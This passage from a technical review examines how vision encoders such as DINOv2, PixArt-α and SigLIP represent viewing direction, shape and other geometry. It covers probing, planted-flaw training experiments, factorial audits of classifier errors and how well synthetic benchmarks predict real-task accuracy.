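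Ding also changed the features inside PixArt-α to find out whether the model uses this plane. Erasing it at block 6 raised the error of the direction decoded one block later from 7° to 37°. Erasing a set of other feature-space directions with at least as much variation raised the error only to 9°. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about direction through the plane. But when Ding forced the plane to represent a different direction while PixArt-α generated an image, the viewpoint turned by at most 7° instead of the intended 90° or 180°. The edit did change the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture. So a probe can find a variable that later layers depend on, even if editing it doesn't change the output as intended.

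### Cylinders, cubes and scanned objects

The low errors outside coverage depend on what is in the scene. Ding rendered the same camera positions with other shapes, lights, colours and floors. The table shows the average error in degrees, first within coverage and then outside it.

| Scene | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Small network on measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 4.5 / 6.5 | 2.6 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 63.4 |
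| Varied light | 6.1 / 8.1 | 2.4 / 6.9 | 3.7 / 67.5 |
| Varied colours | 9.8 / 11.8 | 2.8 / 6.0 | 2.4 / 63.4 |
| Varied floors | 9.7 / 39.8 | 5.6 / 16.7 | 2.4 / 63.4 |
| Cubes at a different angle to the pair in each scene | 4.1 / 9.8 | 2.5 / 31.7 | 4.3 / 79.1 |
| Cubes lined up with the pair | 3.5 / 34.3 | 2.3 / 69.5 | 3.6 / 67.6 |
| Cylinders | 3.0 / 67.8 | 1.2 / 54.6 | 2.6 / 86.5 |
| Shape, colour, floor and light all varied | 17.1 / 58.5 | 6.5 / 34.3 | 8.2 / 76.5 |
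| Scanned household objects | 22.7 / 94.4 | 10.4 / 47.5 | 49.4 / 42.2 |

The clearest warning comes from cylinders, for which DINOv2's error is only 1.2° within coverage, lower than for spheres, but rises to 55° outside it. Ding attributes this to extra cues that cylinders and cubes offer. When a cube always lines up with the pair, its visible faces reveal the viewing direction. How much of a cylinder's top is visible also correlates with direction among the training cameras, but it depends on the camera's height as well. A probe that relies on such cues does better within coverage and worse outside it.

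The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because every view outside coverage also has a camera height not found in any training view from a similar direction. Ding notes that the two changes can't be separated in these data. Adding distant test cameras at familiar heights would show which change causes the errors.

More training scenes did little to help on unfamiliar camera paths. When everything varied, Ding increased the number of scenes from 33 to 132 by adding new appearances but kept the same camera paths. PixArt-α's error on the training paths halved, from 21.3° to 10.6°, but its error on the ellipses fell only from 35.9° to 32.0°. As in the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, adding examples from a familiar range helped less than widening the range.

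Ding placed three-dimensional scans of real household items on textured floors under realistic lighting. The resulting images are still renders, but they look more like photographs than the images of spheres do. None of the models represented direction in a plane shared across these scenes. Instead, each pair of objects had its own code for direction. A probe trained on a single pair was accurate to within about 3° at familiar camera positions, but at unfamiliar ones its error was 84° for PixArt-α and 70° for DINOv2.

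Probes trained on many pairs did better for some models. Outside coverage, the error was only 14° for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 22° for MAE, although neither had a strong shared plane. DINOv2's error fell from 47.5° to 28.2° when Ding averaged the patch vectors over a larger square around each object's centre, so part of its failure came from the readout. Outlines of unrelated household objects don't indicate direction consistently, and the small network's error is 49° even within coverage, so it is no longer a useful reference here.

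The models' ranking therefore changed with the scene's content. PixArt-α and DINOv2 were almost equal on spheres, but PixArt-α did slightly worse than guessing on scanned objects. An auditor who tested only spheres would have missed this difference.

### Rendered and paper polyhedra

To compare renders with photographs directly, researchers need the same objects in both forms. *GIQ* (Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues, 2025) includes renders of 224 polyhedra, from the cube to star-shaped solids with more than 100 faces. For many of these shapes, it also includes photographs of a paper model, about 20 taken indoors and 20 outdoors.

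Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained linear probes to detect three-dimensional symmetries, such as whether a shape looks the same after a quarter turn (four-fold symmetry). They trained the probes only on renders, then tested them on shapes absent from the training set. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on shapes with and without the symmetry, so guessing scores 50%. On photographs of real objects with natural backgrounds and lighting, the probe for DINOv2 reached up to 93% for four-fold symmetry, which shows that a probe trained only on renders can work on real images.

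The probe may still have used a simple cue. Most of the shapes in this test belong to one of a few symmetry families, and a visible detail can reveal which one. For example, shapes with pentagonal faces usually have five-fold symmetry. A baseline that counted the sides of the visible faces would show how much of the accuracy such cues can explain.

In a second test, the task was to tell whether two images show the same shape from different angles. Accuracy was between 93% and 98% on ordinary pairs of renders. Michalkiewicz and colleagues then chose pairs of very similar shapes and compared a render of one with a photograph of the other. Most encoders scored below 60%, where chance is 50%. With a nonlinear probe, SigLIP reached 69% and DINOv2 67%.

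Accuracy fell on similar shapes even when both images were renders, and it fell further when one was a photograph. A readout that depends on fine differences between shapes seems to lose more accuracy between renders and photographs, so the symmetry result doesn't show that every readout carries over.

The task is hard for people too. The 42 participants had 30 seconds per question and averaged 98% on the easy pairs and 68% on the hard ones. The best encoder matched the participants' average, although 68% of them outscored it and the top scorers reached 90%.

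Michalkiewicz and colleagues also asked four vision-language models from early 2025 to name the polyhedra. The models scored below 20% on several families of shapes. Their results were nearly the same for renders and photographs, so poor image quality was not the main obstacle. But naming an unusual solid requires knowing its name as well as recognizing its shape, so these scores are weaker evidence about the encoders than the probe results are.

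### Telling a rotated object from its mirror image

Psychologists have long tested mental rotation by showing people pictures of two block figures and asking whether one is a rotated copy of the other or a mirror image. Both figures have the same parts, so a list of parts isn't enough to answer. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen encoders on this task with rendered block figures, strings of text and realistic scenes of fruit on a table, using 20,000 image pairs for each version.

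The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a ViT trained on labelled photographs, each in three sizes. For every layer, Mason and colleagues averaged the patch vectors of each image and trained a small network on the pair of averages. The network converted each average to 128 numbers, took the absolute differences between the two sets and predicted "rotated" or "mirrored".

Every encoder did better than guessing at some layer when the camera only moved sideways around a block figure. Accuracy fell as the angle between the views grew and, in the fruit scenes, as more of the fruit was hidden. When the camera's height and sideways position could both change freely, only the largest DINOv3 model did better than guessing, and only around layer 18. The paper's title is therefore too strong for the hardest version of the task.

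The middle layers usually gave the best results. Most encoders lost much of the relevant information towards the last layer, although DINOv3 kept it for the fruit scenes and the easier block figures. Similarly, Ding found that the best DINOv2 layer for viewing direction was block 16 of 24.

A version of MAE failed the mental rotation task at every layer. Mason and colleagues suggest that training a network to fill in missing patches does not capture the geometric structure needed for the task. Ding's results contradict the broader claim that such training fails to capture geometric structure in general, because MAE had the lowest error of all eight models on spheres outside coverage. The difference may come from the readouts, since Ding took patch vectors from each object's location, while Mason and colleagues averaged over the whole image, which can blur the arrangement of the parts. An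 encoder can also do well on viewing direction and badly on rotation, because they are different tasks.

### Measuring angles in photographs

Rendered scenes have exact labels, but some photographs have reliable measurements too. Shkolnikov's probes on hand photographs predicted joint angles with an error of about 6°. Shkolnikov also tested head direction, the orientation of household objects, gaze direction and the camera's focal length. The table shows the share of variation that linear probes explained for three encoders.

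| Property | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-joint angles | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Head direction | 61% | 53% | 46% |
| Object orientation | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Gaze direction | 79% | 58% | 55% |
| Focal length | 92% | 91% | 90% |

DINOv3, SigLIP 2, SigLIP, CLIP and InternViT scored so closely on hands that Shkolnikov treats them as interchangeable. On gaze, DINOv3 was more than 20 points ahead of the next encoder. Encoders that score about equally on one kind of measurement can therefore differ widely on another. Pretraining mattered more than architecture. Two networks of different design, both trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs, explained 38% and 41% of the variation in finger angles, about 15 points less than the leading group.

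Shkolnikov checked the probes by shuffling the labels, by replacing the representations with random numbers, and by training on raw pixels. In each case, the predictions were much worse than always answering with the average. The first two checks make it unlikely that the results come from chance or from an error in the procedure. The raw-pixel check is weaker because each image has about 150,000 pixel values and the hand probe had only 6,400 training images, so a linear probe can fit them all perfectly without learning anything useful. A harder baseline would use measurements such as the length and outline of each finger, similar to Ding's measurements of spheres and shadows.

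Most of these tests also use data similar to the probes' training data. The head-direction probes were an exception, because they were tested on four new people. For gaze, however, Shkolnikov split 45,000 images of 15 people at random, so the same faces appeared in training and testing. The focal-length probes may have scored highly because they recognised the room or camera setup and inferred the focal length from that, without using perspective. Holding out whole cameras would test this.

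### Real objects from new angles

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, systematically varied the coverage of camera angles using photographs. They sorted pictures of objects from 15 categories, such as sofas, sinks and toy dragons, by camera angle in steps of 15° from 0° to 90°. They stored patch vectors from some of the angles with their correct labels. To label a patch from a new angle, the system finds the 30 most similar stored patches and combines their labels, so it needs no trained probe.

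The table shows the mean intersection over union on the angles that were not stored.

| Encoder | Stored: 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | Stored: 0°, 45°, 90° | Stored: 0°, 90° | Stored: 0° only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| DINO | 78.2 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| CLIP | 75.5 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| TIPS | 66.7 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 46.2 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
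| SigLIP 2 | 56.4 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 48.1 |

In the first three columns, every test angle lies between two stored angles, while in the last the system has to extrapolate from a single view. DINO scores higher than DINOv2 with four stored angles but about four points lower with only one. TIPS, an encoder trained on images and text, loses 20 points from the first column to the last, while DINOv3 loses less than four. Testing only at angles between stored ones would have missed most of this difference.

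C-RADIOv2 comes from the same family as AM-RADIO, which was trained partly from DINOv2. With one stored angle, C-RADIOv2 scores 22 points below DINOv2. An encoder trained this way may not be as stable as its teacher, even if it shares other strengths with it.

Storing fewer angles also means storing fewer example images, which may explain part of the decline across the columns. Lilova and colleagues therefore also stored only the 0° view and measured each encoder's score as the angle grew. TIPS had the only sudden drop, losing 11.5% of its 0° score in a single step, at 30°. DINOv3's largest single-step drop was 2.1%. The test images at 0° are also the stored ones, which makes a high score easy at that angle and probably exaggerates the first drop for every encoder.

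SigLIP 2 was among the best encoders for finger angles in Shkolnikov's tests but had the lowest score here in three of the four columns. Shkolnikov trained a probe on its features averaged over the image, while Lilova and colleagues compared individual patch vectors without any training. A developer who needs to match parts of an object across views should test the patch vectors directly, because a good score on averaged features may not mean that the patch vectors will match well.

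## Experiments that plant known flaws in the training data

Researchers who test a finished encoder rarely control its training images, so they can often only guess why it fails. They can instead train a network on data with a known flaw and check what it learns. These networks are mostly small because each experiment needs many of them, but they help explain how models with equal accuracy can have different representations.

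The planted flaw is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If every cat in a training set is ginger and every dog is black, colour separates the two just as well as shape does. Only test images that break this pattern, such as a photograph of a black cat, can show which feature a network uses.

### When two features predict the same label

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) rendered 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. They used these images to build training sets in which two features predicted the label equally well. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then used linear probes to measure how well the upper layers encoded each feature.

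Colour was always much easier to read out than shape, and shape was always much easier to read out than texture. In some layers, the weaker feature was even harder to read out than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

The order matched how easily probes could read each feature from the same networks before training, when their weights were random. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest probing an untrained network to predict which features a trained one might use, since this takes little compute.

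A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. In a test on lists of 32 binary numbers, the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network was able to learn the hard feature, since it relied on it when the easy feature was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

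Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined how "easy" a feature is by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest features need one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands needs four.

Shah and colleagues also built an image version by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, learned to classify these images perfectly. They then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling the photographs had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were informative.

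Ignoring the photographs did not lower accuracy, because the digits were enough to classify the images. In another dataset, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simplest feature, but 100% using any one of several complex features. The networks relied only on the simplest feature and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%.

Relying on one feature also makes a network easier to fool, because an attacker only has to change that feature. On the digit-and-photograph images, adding one small fixed pattern to any image misled the network, and over 99% of the change fell on the digit. Neither averaging several networks nor training on attacked examples made the networks use the complex features.

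Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such results come from partly artificial data because the field has no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a pretrained ViT. Photographs also rarely contain a cue as simple and reliable as a 0 or a 1, so completely ignoring the other features is probably an extreme case.

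### Features learned equally well but stored unequally

A general-purpose encoder has to keep many features at once. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) therefore trained networks to predict several independent features, each through a separate output. In the simplest test, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

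The network predicted both features perfectly on new data. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the representation than the other did. A plot of the two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it, so learning order explains only part of it. Frequency also matters, since a feature present in 10% of the examples explained less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

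A linear probe can compensate for a faint feature by giving it large weights, but the strongest features dominate comparisons based on angles between vectors or nearest neighbours. An encoder can therefore pass a probe for a property and fail a similarity test for it. This may be another reason SigLIP 2 did well on finger angles in Shkolnikov's probes but badly when Lilova and colleagues matched patch vectors directly.

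Faint features may also be less stable. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the representation along one feature's direction, the network's answer about the hard feature flipped after a much smaller push than its answer about the easy one.

The results on images show that a developer can't predict from simplicity alone which features a new encoder will represent most strongly. With one object per image, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour fastest. With three objects per image and two-way labels, both represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

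*Representation biases* (2025) confirms the general tendency and cites work from 2024 that found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. It also points out that a network can encode a complex feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas all the natural encodings of a linear feature are equivalent. A measurement that detects only one encoding can therefore underestimate a complex feature.

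### Identical training, different failures

Two networks can differ even if they have the same design and learned from the same images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained model, from the same starting weights. The table shows mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

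| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. A network's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images. The seed has a much smaller effect on ObjectNet, where the choice of encoder matters far more. Web-DINO and Franca, for example, were 15 points apart there.

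The BiT results show that fine-tuning alone can produce such differences, because every copy started from the same pretrained weights. Freezing the encoder removes this source of variation, since a linear probe trained to its optimum normally gives the same classifier from any starting point. However, the encoder still comes from one training run.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They fine-tuned ten copies with different random seeds and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type.

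Retraining with several seeds can help a developer find the cause of a failure. If a shortcut in the data caused it, all the copies should tend to fail in the same way. If only some copies fail, the training data did not determine the behaviour, so it varied by chance. The developer can then add images that do determine it, or test the copies under the new conditions and keep the best one.

### Networks that draw the same picture

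*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match on every possible input. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputting that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its complete behaviour, and each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

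The first group of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from each set of 15. The site's software then altered and combined the networks that drew those pictures. Kumar and colleagues took three of the resulting networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple. For each, they built a network of the same architecture with random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same picture.

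The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their neurons differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' patterns are irregular, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that the network computes one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face. "Entangled" means that things affect each other when they should be independent.

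Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred networks, single weights could open the skull's mouth, close one of its eyes or swing the apple's stem. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorted the picture without producing a meaningful variation. The contrast between the two skull networks remained when they changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained networks also had disorganised representations when they used a standard activation function.

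Kumar and colleagues judged this striking difference by eye on three pictures. It also can't be attributed to gradient descent alone, because the bred networks differed in other ways. They started small and grew gradually, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. People also chose which pictures to breed from, which probably favoured networks that produce meaningful variations. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolution produced bloated networks when it was aimed at a fixed target picture without human choices. This suggests that training towards a fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

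### Do large encoders have the same problem?

The skull networks show that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internal representations. They are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is in large encoders, because a network that draws one skull has only one example of symmetry to learn from, while an encoder learns from millions of images or more. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and leave that experiment to future work.

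The skull experiment also uses no new inputs, so it doesn't measure whether a disorganised representation makes a network less accurate on unfamiliar images. It changes the network's weights, which resembles fine-tuning rather than using a frozen encoder.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on examples of inconsistent behaviour. The language model GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 solved both, which the researchers acknowledge could mean either that it has a more unified way of adding or that its training covered more cases.

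The experiments on rendered scenes give more direct but mixed evidence about image encoders. Uselis and colleagues found that pretrained encoders partly represent an object as a sum of its properties, which is the opposite of entanglement. But in Ding's scenes with scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own code for viewing direction, as would be expected in a fractured representation.

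Two papers from 2026 suggest that ordinary training can produce well-organised representations under the right conditions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking all the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each one separately takes 10. In some of the tests, the transformers were large enough for either approach, and nothing in the data labelled the separate processes. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell to about 10.

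Unlike a single picture of a skull, these data contained many combinations of independently varying parts, which may explain why the transformers separated the parts and the skull network did not. The sequences were also much tidier than photographs. When the processes were not fully independent, the transformers still separated them early in training, even though this made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

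In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training method instead. They added a second, smaller network that compresses and reconstructs the main network's activity, and penalised the main network when the reconstruction was poor. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular patterns than one trained normally.

The method also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With the extra network, the transformer needed about one-twelfth as many training steps as an ordinary one to solve at least 99% of new problems. Both transformers had a standard penalty on large weights.

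Kumar and colleagues had suggested that well-organised representations might need an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. The new result, from a team that includes two of those researchers, suggests that a suitable penalty may be enough. The evidence so far comes from one picture and one kind of arithmetic. The version of the penalty that works on individual neurons is also impractical for large datasets.

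### A factorial audit of a flawed classifier

Inspecting every neuron isn't practical for a large model, but a developer can measure how its errors depend on the content of an image. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, did this with analysis of variance, a standard statistical method. It groups the test images by one factor, such as position, and calculates

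F = variation between the group averages / variation within the groups,

with each part adjusted for the number of groups and images. Suppose a model's losses are 1 and 3 on two images with the object on the left, and 5 and 7 on two images with it on the right. The group averages are 2 and 6, the adjusted variation is 16 between groups and 2 within them, and F is 8. If position had no effect, F would usually be close to 1.

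Sarkar tested the method on dSprites, a collection of simple images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The task was to name the shape. The 30,000 training images had two planted flaws. Squares appeared only on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the images included only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. A small convolutional network trained on them classified every training image correctly, but only 49.9% of test images that mixed all the factors evenly.

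For the audit, Sarkar used 5,000 other evenly mixed images. The last column shows F after further training to correct the flaws.

| Factor | Planted flaw | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | none (this is the label) | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Orientation | only 5 of 40 values | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Scale | none | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | tied to shape | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |

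The audit detected both flaws. Orientation had a high F, and accuracy dropped most on orientations missing from the training data, so Sarkar classified it as a coverage gap. Horizontal position had a statistically significant effect although it shouldn't affect the answer, so Sarkar classified it as a shortcut.

However, scale and vertical position were also significant. By Sarkar's rule, a significant factor with no coverage gap counts as a shortcut, but neither is labelled in the results. Scale had a higher F than the planted shortcut, perhaps because small shapes are harder to recognise. A developer who didn't already know about the flaws might have tried to fix scale first.

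The low F for horizontal position follows from the method. Suppose a network judged shape purely by position. It would call everything on the left a square, so it would be right about squares and wrong about ellipses and hearts. In the middle and on the right, it would also be right about one shape in three. Its average error would be the same at every position, so F would be low despite the shortcut. In Sarkar's test, horizontal position explains only about 1% of the variation in loss, calculated from F and the number of images, while orientation explains about a quarter.

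Grouping images by both shape and position would be a better test for this kind of shortcut, because it would show that the model fails on squares on the right and hearts on the left. Sarkar notes that some cases may require analyzing how factors interact in this way.

Sarkar also describes a smaller audit that needs only eight images, with each factor set to a high or low value. This version would handle shortcuts worse because the values of the first two factors determine the value of the fourth, so an interaction between the first two would look exactly like an effect of the fourth.

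### Targeted images against uniform sampling

Sarkar added 3,000 images to correct the flaws. Two thousand showed shapes in many orientations, and the other 1,000 formed pairs that differed only in horizontal position. One version of the training also penalized the model for representing the two images in a pair differently. Sarkar compared these methods with adding 3,000 images drawn evenly from all combinations of factors.

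| Images added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted, with the penalty | 75.1% |
| Targeted, without the penalty | 79.0% |
| Random sample of all factors | 82.4% |
| Domain randomisation | 85.1% |

Domain randomisation means varying every factor of a synthetic scene widely. Domain randomisation and the random sample both drew on the full, balanced range of images, and both beat the targeted images without any diagnosis. Sarkar treats them as ideal reference points because the test images came from the same balanced range. But a developer who controls the image generator can sample that range too, so both methods are fair alternatives to targeting. Sarkar gives only one accuracy for each method, and the 2.7-point gap between these two suggests that small differences in this table may be due to chance.

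The targeted images may have done worse because they fixed each flaw separately. According to Sarkar, images that fill a coverage gap take their other factors from the original training data, which presumably kept squares on the left and hearts on the right. If the position pairs also used only the familiar orientations, the network never trained on a shape with both a new position and a new orientation. Uniform sampling includes these combinations, and Uselis and colleagues found that new combinations helped far more than extra images of familiar ones.

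In a second experiment, Sarkar trained a network to label every pixel in simple scenes with three objects. Only the objects' material varied across the 500 training scenes. The lighting, background and camera angle stayed the same, and no objects were occluded. Targeted images raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 94.8 to 99.8 with the penalty and to 99.95 without it. Uniform sampling raised it to 100.

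The audit found that the original network's errors depended most on how complex the background was (F = 89.8). The background was plain in every training scene, so it couldn't have helped the network predict a label. The problem is therefore better described as a coverage gap than as a shortcut, which is Sarkar's term. A coverage gap also has a simpler remedy, which is to add training scenes with varied backgrounds.

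Training with the penalty reduced F for background complexity to 9.8, but F rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that the network used the freed capacity to rely on other irrelevant cues.

F is a ratio, though, so it can rise sharply even as the errors become very small. At an overlap of 99.8, hardly any errors remain, and F for camera angle would be high if most of them occurred at one angle. Reporting the average loss at each angle would show whether the increase matters. The rise for scale in the dSprites test is harder to dismiss, because a quarter of the answers were still wrong. In both experiments, training on the targeted images without the penalty gave better results.

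### Deciding which images to add

If a shortcut causes the failure, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help. Shah and colleagues' networks did not lack data, because they learned the complex features from the same number of examples once the simplest feature was removed. The developer instead needs images in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, such as black cats and ginger dogs, and a few may not be enough. In the dataset with the 95% feature, that feature was uninformative in 10% of the examples, yet the networks still did not use features that were always right.

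*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a model's preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data contain equal numbers of images from each group and no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex to learn. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy for each group and may have to collect extra images of the harder ones.

When a renderer can easily vary every relevant factor, Sarkar's results favour sampling all the factors evenly first, then auditing for remaining weaknesses. An audit could be more useful when each new image is expensive, as with labelled medical scans, because it could show which conditions to collect images for first. Sarkar did not test this case, and the experiments used small networks trained from scratch, not large pretrained encoders.

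An audit can only cover factors that the image generator can change, and it assumes that they change independently. To test what happens when they don't, Sarkar built a faulty generator in which changing the drawing style also changed the object's size. F for style rose from 2.4 with a correct generator to 7.1 with the faulty one, and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. The fault was visible only in this comparison, so a developer with a single generator would have to check its images directly, for example by measuring object sizes in each style.

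An audit of the errors in a system built on a frozen encoder doesn't show whether the developer should retrain the probe or the encoder. The developer can first retrain the probe on the new images, which takes less compute than retraining the encoder. If accuracy recovers on separate test images with new combinations of factors, the encoder can stay as it is.

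## Whether test scores predict performance on real images

A test on noise or rendered scenes helps a developer choose an encoder only if encoders that do well on it also tend to do well on real photographs. Researchers check this by scoring many encoders and comparing the scores with accuracy on real tasks. SynBench computes its scores from synthetic images, while other methods use real photographs without their labels and measure either the geometry of the representations or how much they change when an image is altered slightly.

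### The SynBench score and 27 real tasks

The SynBench score compares an encoder's results on Gaussian images with the theoretical optimum. Ko and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between this score and mean accuracy on the 27 linear-probe tasks in the CLIP paper. The correlation covers only five of the ten main encoders, because accuracies were not available for the rest. It also depends on scores from 32,768 training images, not the 2,048 used for the main ranking. Adding four EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, lowered the correlation to 0.88.

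| Encoder | SynBench score | Mean accuracy on 27 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.58 | 75.5% |
| ResNet50-SimCLRv2 | 0.81 | 75.4% |
| ResNet101-SimCLRv2 | 0.87 | 75.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.59 | 74.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.09 | 73.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.17 | 73.1% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.19 | 72.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.02 | 72.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.19 | 72.5% |

The original five encoders (the ViTs and ResNets) differ by at most 2.9 points in mean accuracy. Much of their 0.92 correlation comes from ViT-B/32, which is far below the other four on both measures. Without it, the correlation is 0.48. The 90% confidence interval is 0.40 to 0.99 for the original five encoders and 0.61 to 0.97 for all nine. Both intervals assume that the encoders are independent, but several share a design and training data, so the real uncertainty is greater.

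The nine encoders also fall into two groups: four score above 0.5 and average 75.2% accuracy, while five score below 0.2 and average 72.9%. If we record only whether each score exceeds 0.5, the correlation with accuracy is 0.91, slightly higher than for the full score. Within the EfficientNet family, the less accurate network in every pair has the higher score, apart from one tie. These results suggest that the score can separate weaker encoders from stronger ones, but they give little reason to trust it when comparing two encoders of similar quality.

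### Comparison with simpler measures

Ko and colleagues also tried six other measures on the Gaussian images, but left two out of the correlations because they often gave no exact value at small sample sizes. Of the remaining four, validation loss is the error of an ordinary probe on new Gaussian images. Minimum description length measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels as it learns from more examples. LogME estimates how well a linear model on the representations explains the labels, without training a probe. SFDA measures how well the classes separate after a version of Fisher's discriminant analysis.

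The table shows each measure's correlation with mean accuracy on the 27 tasks. Lower loss and shorter descriptions are better, so the signs for those two measures are reversed to make higher always better.

| Measure | Five encoders, 2,048 images | Five encoders, 32,768 images | Nine encoders, 2,048 images | Nine encoders, 32,768 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBench | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
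| Validation loss | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Description length | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| SFDA | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

SynBench's lead is clearest at the small sample size of 2,048 images, but even there it is uncertain. By the formula Ko and colleagues use, the 90% interval for SynBench's correlation of 0.79 runs from −0.09 to 0.98, and the interval for the validation loss from −0.50 to 0.94. With 32,768 images and five encoders, the loss of an ordinary probe predicts performance equally well, so the theory behind SynBench adds no measurable benefit at that size.

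They also compared the score with accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet. Across the same five encoders, mean accuracy on the 27 tasks has a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs and 0.57 with accuracy on a set of especially hard photographs. With so few encoders, these figures are as uncertain as the others.

### Tasks that disagree with one another

The correlation with average accuracy hides large differences between tasks. Across the original five encoders, the SynBench score has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on Country211 (guessing the country where a photograph was taken), 0.91 on satellite scenes and 0.90 on car models. The correlation is close to zero for food photographs and negative for seven of the 27 tasks, including CIFAR-10 (−0.30), CIFAR-100 (−0.50) and Flowers (−0.64). With only five encoders, a single correlation of −0.64 could arise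 by chance, but it gives someone building a flower classifier no evidence that an encoder with a higher score will do better.

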